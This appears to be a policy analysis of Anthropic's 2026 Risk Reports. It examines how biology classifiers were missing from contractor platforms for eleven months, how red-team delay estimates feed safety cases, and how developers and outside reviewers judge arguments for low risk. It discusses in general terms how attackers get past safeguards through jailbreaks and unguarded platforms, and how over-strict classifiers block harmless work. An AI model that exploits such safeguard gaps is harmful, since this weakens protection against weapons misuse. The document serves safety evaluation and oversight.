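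None of the five biological cases involved the Fable or Mythos models. The stricter classifiers on Fable may have stopped or discouraged misuse, or the people misusing the newer models may have been better at hiding it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common misuse is on any model.

### Whether the February verdict was right

A risk rating describes what could have happened, so the absence of known harm does not make the February rating correct. In the earlier example of a capable model, an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of getting sustained help while the safeguards worked, and the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 a year. If a quarter of serious attackers would have found and used the contractor route, the chance of getting help was about 29 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe was about 1 in 170 a year. At either rate, a catastrophe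 in any one year is unlikely.

If only one attacker in 100 would have used the route, the risk was about a fifth higher than the developer thought. An attacker would first have had to realise that a job at a data-labelling vendor was worth having, and perhaps very few would have. Anthropic's footnote about hiring suggests that getting hired would not have been the main difficulty.

The February report had left the contractor platforms out of its assessment, and Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low". This revision is right even if the risk really was very low, because the report's argument for that rating was incomplete. Its claim that attackers rarely get sustained help depended on the classifiers running wherever people could use the models, and the published threat variants did not include a platform without classifiers.

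Unlike a jailbreak that nobody had found, this gap was a setting on Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic could have known about it in February. A tester could have found it by sending one dangerous question through a contractor account and seeing that nothing blocked the answer. Anthropic was therefore more confident in February than its checks justified, whatever the true risk was.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, called the new rating for known weapons a "quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" is a little harsh, because Anthropic published the change along with embarrassing details it could have left out. But the gap ended in April, and the public rating stayed at "very low" until mid-August. Anyone who relied on that rating in those months had a verdict based on an incomplete list of platforms.

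The discovery gave Anthropic no similar reason to change its February rating for novel weapons. That rating was already "low", and it rested on the models' limited ability to help, which does not depend on whether the classifiers were on.

### The chance of other gaps

Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was exactly the right concern. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

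Suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident that it keeps careful track of where its safeguards run. If it does, there is a 5 per cent chance that some platform has a serious unnoticed gap. If its record-keeping is poor, the chance is 50 per cent. Overall, the chance of such a gap is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

Now the developer finds one. Careful record-keeping accounts for 0.04 of that 0.14 and poor record-keeping for the other 0.10, so the probability that its records are poor rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. If further gaps are just as likely as the first was, the chance that another exists is

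0.29 × 0.05 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37

Even after closing the gap it found, the developer should think another gap is much more likely than it did before the discovery. If another gap would also raise an attacker's chance of getting help from 5 to 29 per cent, the average chance, allowing for the possibility that no other gap exists, rises from about 8 to 14 per cent. The expected risk therefore rises by about two-thirds.

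The developer can bring the figure down again by searching for other gaps. Suppose it checks all its other platforms with a method that would find 80 per cent of such gaps, and finds none. The chance that one remains falls from 37 per cent to about 11 per cent, slightly below where it started. But the method must be able to find gaps on platforms that nobody had thought to list, because rechecking the platforms on the old list would not have found this one.

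Other failures at Anthropic give some reason to take the pessimistic side of this calculation seriously. thezvi points out that the company's mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts of misbehaving AI out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic also thought it had fixed almost all the errors that exposed a model's private reasoning to the process that scores it during training, then found more. Neither failure involved biology, but in both cases Anthropic believed a control was working when it wasn't.

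The cybersecurity incidents were similar. According to thezvi, Anthropic did not notice them until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. US Representative Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic's account of its later search refers to four. Either another came to light or the company counted them differently.

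Anthropic has since begun to address the underlying problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes offline monitoring that now covers most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic took these measures in response to the cybersecurity incidents, but the contractor platforms also ended up with weaker protection by accident. Extending the same controls to biological classifiers would make a repeat less likely.

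Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, may not have looked, or may have found some and kept quiet, and it is hard to tell which from their silence.

### Whether one step was enough

Anthropic raised its February rating by one step, from "very low" to "low". There is a reasonable case that this was enough. The company found no clear misuse, outsiders had no obvious way to learn about the gap, and serious attackers are rare. The weakness was also on platforms for paid workers, which the public could not simply sign up for. If each step on the scale stands for a tenfold increase in risk, the gap would have raised the risk by less than one step, even on the pessimistic assumption that a quarter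 of attackers would have used it.

The case for raising the rating is that the gap lasted nearly a year, an attacker could probably have got hired, and the fault that disabled blocking also disabled detection. Separately, the discovery made Anthropic's other assurances less reliable, which also supports a higher rating. If each step in the rating represents a doubling, a sixfold increase would move the February rating up more than two steps, beyond "low".

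Anthropic has not said how large a step is, so nobody outside can show that one was too few.

A one-step change in the verdict is defensible for the gap itself, because so few attackers were likely to know about it. It is harder to defend as a response to everything learned from the discovery, since the chance of further gaps applies to August as well as February.

Anthropic has rated the risk from known weapons "low" for both February and August. In February its models were weaker, but the classifiers were missing from a platform with 50,000 users. By August that gap was closed, but the models were stronger and the company had more reason to suspect other gaps. The risks in the two months might be about equal. thezvi, who would have raised the misalignment rating to "medium", was content with "low" for biology. But the scale is so coarse that the risk could change a lot in either direction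 without changing the rating, which would still have been "low" if the risk had doubled.

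## What an adequate argument for low risk must contain

A developer can be right that a risk is low and still give poor reasons for thinking so. Outsiders usually see only the reasons, so they need a way to judge the argument without knowing the true level of risk.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one chapter of Anthropic's February report. In that chapter, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

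### What METR disputed

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer.

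Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", but dropped this point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR also warned that following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

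METR disputed the reasoning too, arguing that ruling out full automation was not enough because research could speed up dangerously if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences without arguing that models would automate AI research before the others.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence beyond Anthropic's, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

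METR did not review the chapters on biological weapons, but the same distinction applies to them. Anthropic's "very low" rating for known weapons may have been correct in February because so few people attempt an attack, even though the argument for it did not account for the contractor platforms. A good argument should be likely to lead to a different verdict if the risk is high. Six things would help: a probability range for a stated period, an explicit safety case, a test of what happens if each premise fails, an allowance for unknown gaps, conditions set in advance for changing the verdict, and review by someone with no stake in release.

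### A probability, a period and a size of harm

A probability means little unless the developer also states how severe an event it covers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the California law but might not count in either company's assessment.

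The *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation set a basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people, and a tougher objective of 1 in 10 million. The top of Anthropic's August range for novel weapons is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 1 in 500 a year. That is 200 times the basic level, and the event would be far deadlier. The comparison is partly unfair because Anthropic's range covers the whole scenario while the nuclear figure covers only one site's contribution, but Anthropic has not published a figure for its own contribution.

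One objection is that such numbers would be guesses that look like measurements. Nuclear safety has had this problem. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chances of serious accidents at American reactors. Reviewers later found that it greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

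The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five cores have melted, or about one per 4,000 years of operation. The American benchmark for core damage is one per 10,000 years of operation. This record is a good reason to distrust very low estimates of meltdown risk, though it doesn't prove any particular estimate wrong, because the reactors varied in design and regulation.

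AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the nuclear industry's, but nuclear engineers also base their risk estimates on the failures of pumps, valves and generators, which break often enough to count. A developer has similar records of how long each jailbreak took to fix, how many hours a classifier was down and how many test attacks got through. These records are a less reliable basis for prediction than a pump's failure history, because attackers look for weak points and change their methods. A developer could still use them to estimate a range for how often safeguards fail, instead of just calling failures "rare".

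Anthropic already makes rough estimates of expected damage for some threats when it decides which to study. Publishing a wide range for expected damage would be more informative than "low, but with substantial uncertainty", because readers could see how bad the upper end was.

### From red-team hours to expected deaths

A safety case has to show where a range comes from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For an AI model, the environment includes every platform on which people can use it.

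Clymer and colleagues set out a full example argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer first turns a rating such as "low" into a numerical limit on expected harm. It then argues that the model could push expected harm above the limit only through the kind of attack the developer has studied, that its safeguards and procedures keep the risk from that attack below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

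The evidence for the safeguards comes from red-teaming. Experts write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need, and the developer records how long each red teamer takes to get useful answers. Banning red teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their totals the time it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account. A separate team measures that time.

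The developer then compares this effort with the time attackers are willing to spend. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the expected yearly harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how long attackers keep working and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. As before, the harm the model adds is the difference between the result with the guarded model available and the result without it.

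In this calculation, safeguards work only by delaying attackers. An attacker who gets 60 answers despite the safeguards is as likely to succeed as one who gets 60 answers freely, but takes longer to get them.

Suppose that 70 per cent of attackers give up within a month, 20 per cent after three months and 10 per cent after a year. With an unguarded model, the project takes 60 days, and anyone who finishes has a 5 per cent chance of success. Nobody could succeed within a year without the model. There are two attempts a year, and a successful attack kills a million people.

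| Delay from safeguards | Length of project | Attackers who finish | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 30% | 30,000 |
| 25 days | 85 days | 30% | 30,000 |
| 40 days | 100 days | 10% | 10,000 |
| 320 days | 380 days | 0% | 0 |

If the red team's results suggested a delay of 40 days but real attackers needed only 25, the developer would underestimate the harm by a factor of three. Real attackers would not all give up on the same few dates, so the estimated harm would change more gradually with the delay. But the estimate would still depend on how many people are prepared to work for three months or more, and the developer would have to get that number from a survey of experts.

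The calculation also assumes that safeguards do not change which questions attackers ask, and that the model does not lead more people to try or make a successful attack more deadly. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. It is therefore least suitable for assessing the risk from a skilled attacker who needs one missing answer.

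A safety case can look more rigorous than it is. In this example, at least six of its supporting claims rely on expert judgement. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own procedures and on the belief that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Anthropic's contractor platforms, however, lost their classifiers for eleven months because of a setting inside Anthropic. A safety case on this pattern would not have covered that gap unless someone had asked how the developer itself might switch off its safeguards.

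The example follows the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025). The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans further assessment after release, and explains why this is enough. Testing has to continue because many more people can look for weaknesses once a model is public.

Clymer and colleagues draw on the same guidance to recommend giving red teamers at least the information and resources an attacker would have, paying them for success, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. Anthropic's bug bounty pays for success, but it cannot show where the classifier is running.

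### When a premise fails

A developer can find the weak points in its argument by assuming each premise in turn is false and re-estimating the risk. In February Anthropic did this for the premise that attackers need help over weeks or months, and said it would be less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges were enough. According to thezvi, the August chapter on misalignment also acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models were good at acting covertly.

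Anthropic does not appear to have published such a test for the premise that its classifiers were running. If they were not running on some platform, an attacker there would not need a jailbreak, so it would not matter that jailbreaks were rare, produced worse answers or got fixed. Several other premises depended on this one, which was a good reason to check it first.

Any argument fails if enough of its premises are false, so testing an argument by assuming its premises fail could make every risk look high. A developer can avoid this by weighting each failure by its probability. If a premise has a 5 per cent chance of being false and its failure would make the risk ten times higher, allowing for it raises the expected risk by 45 per cent. If a premise has a 20 per cent chance of being false and its failure would raise the risk by half, allowing for it raises the expected risk by 10 per cent.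 The first premise deserves more attention, although it is less likely to be wrong.

### Room for gaps nobody has found

Some failures will not match any premise on the list. Anthropic said in August that finding the contractor gap made it think other similar gaps were more likely. That is a reason to rate the risk somewhat higher than the known evidence suggests.

It is hard to decide how much to allow for undiscovered gaps. One serious coverage gap in about a year is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one every 40 years and more than five a year. A developer could choose an allowance so small that it makes no difference or so large that any model looks dangerous. It can narrow the choice by searching for gaps and publishing how well its search finds gaps planted as a test.

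The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires an allowance of this kind. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Signatories must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, usually based on measurable levels of capability, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. The criteria have to include a safety margin for weaknesses in testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that someone bypasses or deactivates. The last item fits the contractor platforms. But each developer chooses and justifies the size of its own margin, so signing the code does not establish that its margin is large enough.

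### Triggers for changing the verdict

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer must act before its estimated risk crosses the limit, by improving the safeguards within a month or restricting access to the model. Anthropic was much vaguer in February. It thought that if public jailbreaks turned out to be far more common than it expected, it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations", but it did not specify how common they would have to be or what it would then do.

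thezvi criticised a similar promise in the August chapter on misalignment, asking Anthropic to specify when a measure would be required and what it would involve. For biology, a developer could commit to revising its public rating within two weeks if a universal jailbreak stayed open for more than 30 days, or if more than 1,000 people had used a platform without classifiers. Under the second rule, Anthropic would have had to correct its February rating soon after it discovered the gap, without waiting for the next scheduled report.

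Good triggers can be hard to choose. Anthropic's first scaling policy included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to leave room for models to grow before they became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It then changed the policy. A trigger can also discourage staff from looking for the problem that would set it off. Repair times and platform coverage are better choices than predictions of future capability because a developer can measure them directly, and an outsider can check whether it did.

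### Who may check

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of the company's board, the power to request outside review of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. That report corrected an earlier verdict and disclosed a failure nobody had caught for eleven months, so it is hard to think of a better occasion for one. thezvi thought the trust should at least request a review of the next report.

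Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to check the August draft against internal messages, documents and code. The review criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. This is an easy way to find omissions, but a model made by Anthropic cannot replace an independent reviewer.

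Some redactions are necessary because a complete account of the safeguards would help attackers. In February Anthropic withheld one of the routes an attacker might take and an entire section on one of its safeguards, so ordinary readers cannot tell whether the argument covers everything it should. SB 53 requires developers that redact certain safety documents to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Someone independent still has to read that version, as SecureBio did for the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons.

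Outside evaluators are gaining access and freedom to publish. When METR reviewed the February chapter on automated research, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

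These arrangements may do little to strengthen the conclusions about biological risk, because METR acknowledged in its review that it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. Someone with that expertise would need similar access.

Review also takes time. METR began its review on 6 March and delivered its findings on 27 April, but those findings did not apply to the more capable Mythos Preview. If a developer releases a model every few months, its latest model could always be newer than the one reviewers have assessed. The developer could reduce this problem by having reviewers examine the parts of the argument that change slowly, such as the list of platforms and the repair process, before a new model is ready.

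### What counts as "a strong argument"

Anthropic's policy recommends an industry-wide standard for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The developer of such a model should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic says this will probably require precautions against opportunistic theft and strong evidence that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat the safeguards for long. For novel weapons, the argument must hold even against well-resourced attackers.

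Anthropic avoids more specific rules because it cannot yet predict which tests and safeguards will be needed. That is reasonable in a field changing this quickly, but it leaves open who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide, ideally through regulation. In February, however, it judged its own argument and concluded it had made "a sufficiently strong case".

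The wording could also let a developer meet the criterion for known weapons while leaving 50,000 people with unguarded access. For those weapons, the criterion covers "product surfaces" and stolen weights, and a platform where contractors rate answers is arguably neither. The policy mentions less restricted internal tools, and misuse by employees and contractors, only at its threshold for models that can automate research or dramatically speed it up.

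SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly publishes a weak argument may therefore still comply.

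### How strict to be

Stricter safeguards can also do harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a weaker model, it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. People in other fields got the new model sooner, while most of the harm from the restriction fell on biologists and doctors.

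Dangerous and useful work can be very similar. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. Attackers are also rare. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million harmless biology questions a month and 100 from attackers. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it blocks 500,000 harmless questions to stop at most 100 from attackers.

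The August revision of Fable 5's classifier shows that a developer can sometimes interfere less with harmless uses without deliberately accepting more danger. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and then retrained it, which cut the diversions by about 85 per cent. It chose to keep a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but it published no figure for how many it missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change also helped attackers.

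The right level of blocking depends on both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. In the earlier example of a capable model, a stricter classifier that cut an attacker's chance of getting sustained help from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would prevent 200 expected deaths a year. If it also delayed medical research that would have saved more lives than that, it would do more harm than good.

Unlike requiring a stricter classifier, requiring a better argument would not block any researchers. Reading the remaining red-team transcripts, publishing repair times or stating a probability range would mainly take staff time, so there is a strong case for holding the argument to a high standard. But the standard could become so strict that it amounts to a ban, for example if a developer had to prove a tiny failure rate with thousands of realistic attacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that excessively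 cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

It makes sense to demand a more thorough argument when more depends on the safeguards. A short argument may be enough for an older model that could do little harm even without safeguards. A model such as Fable 5 needs a full safety case because Anthropic's own assessments suggest it could significantly help an attacker if its safeguards failed.

### Scoring the February argument

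Anthropic's February argument about known weapons met none of the six standards in full.

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability range and period | Not met | "Very low but not negligible" came with no probability, period or expected harm |
| Explicit safety case | Partly met | Anthropic set out its premises and evidence but no numerical limit, and did not estimate the combined risk from all the routes |
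| Test of each premise | Partly met | It considered whether short exchanges might be enough, but not whether classifiers might be missing from a platform |
| Allowance for unknown gaps | Not met | It expected classifier failures to be rare and made no stated allowance for a long one |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Not met | It listed things to monitor but no result that would change the verdict |
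| Independent review | Partly met | SecureBio read the unredacted chapters, but Anthropic decided whether its own argument was strong enough |

Some of these scores are debatable. Anthropic disclosed far more of its reasoning than the word "partly" suggests, and outsiders could not have identified most of the weaknesses without that detail. This was also the company's first Risk Report, and nobody had required it to meet these standards.

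The missing allowance is the most serious failure because the report described a procedure that should have reduced the need for one. Anthropic wrote that it periodically inventoried its models across platforms and checked that the safeguards still applied. Either the inventory left out the contractor platforms or the check failed to detect that their classifiers were off. An outside reviewer could have asked for the inventory and tested a sample of the listed platforms, including those that only workers could use.

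The February evidence supported a rating of "probably low" reasonably well. Serious attackers are rare, most known jailbreaks seemed to make answers worse, and Anthropic had found no public jailbreak in nine months. To justify "very low", Anthropic also needed to show that repairs were fast and that the classifiers were running everywhere they should have been. But it had already admitted that repairs were slower than it had hoped, and it had not tested the classifiers on every platform.
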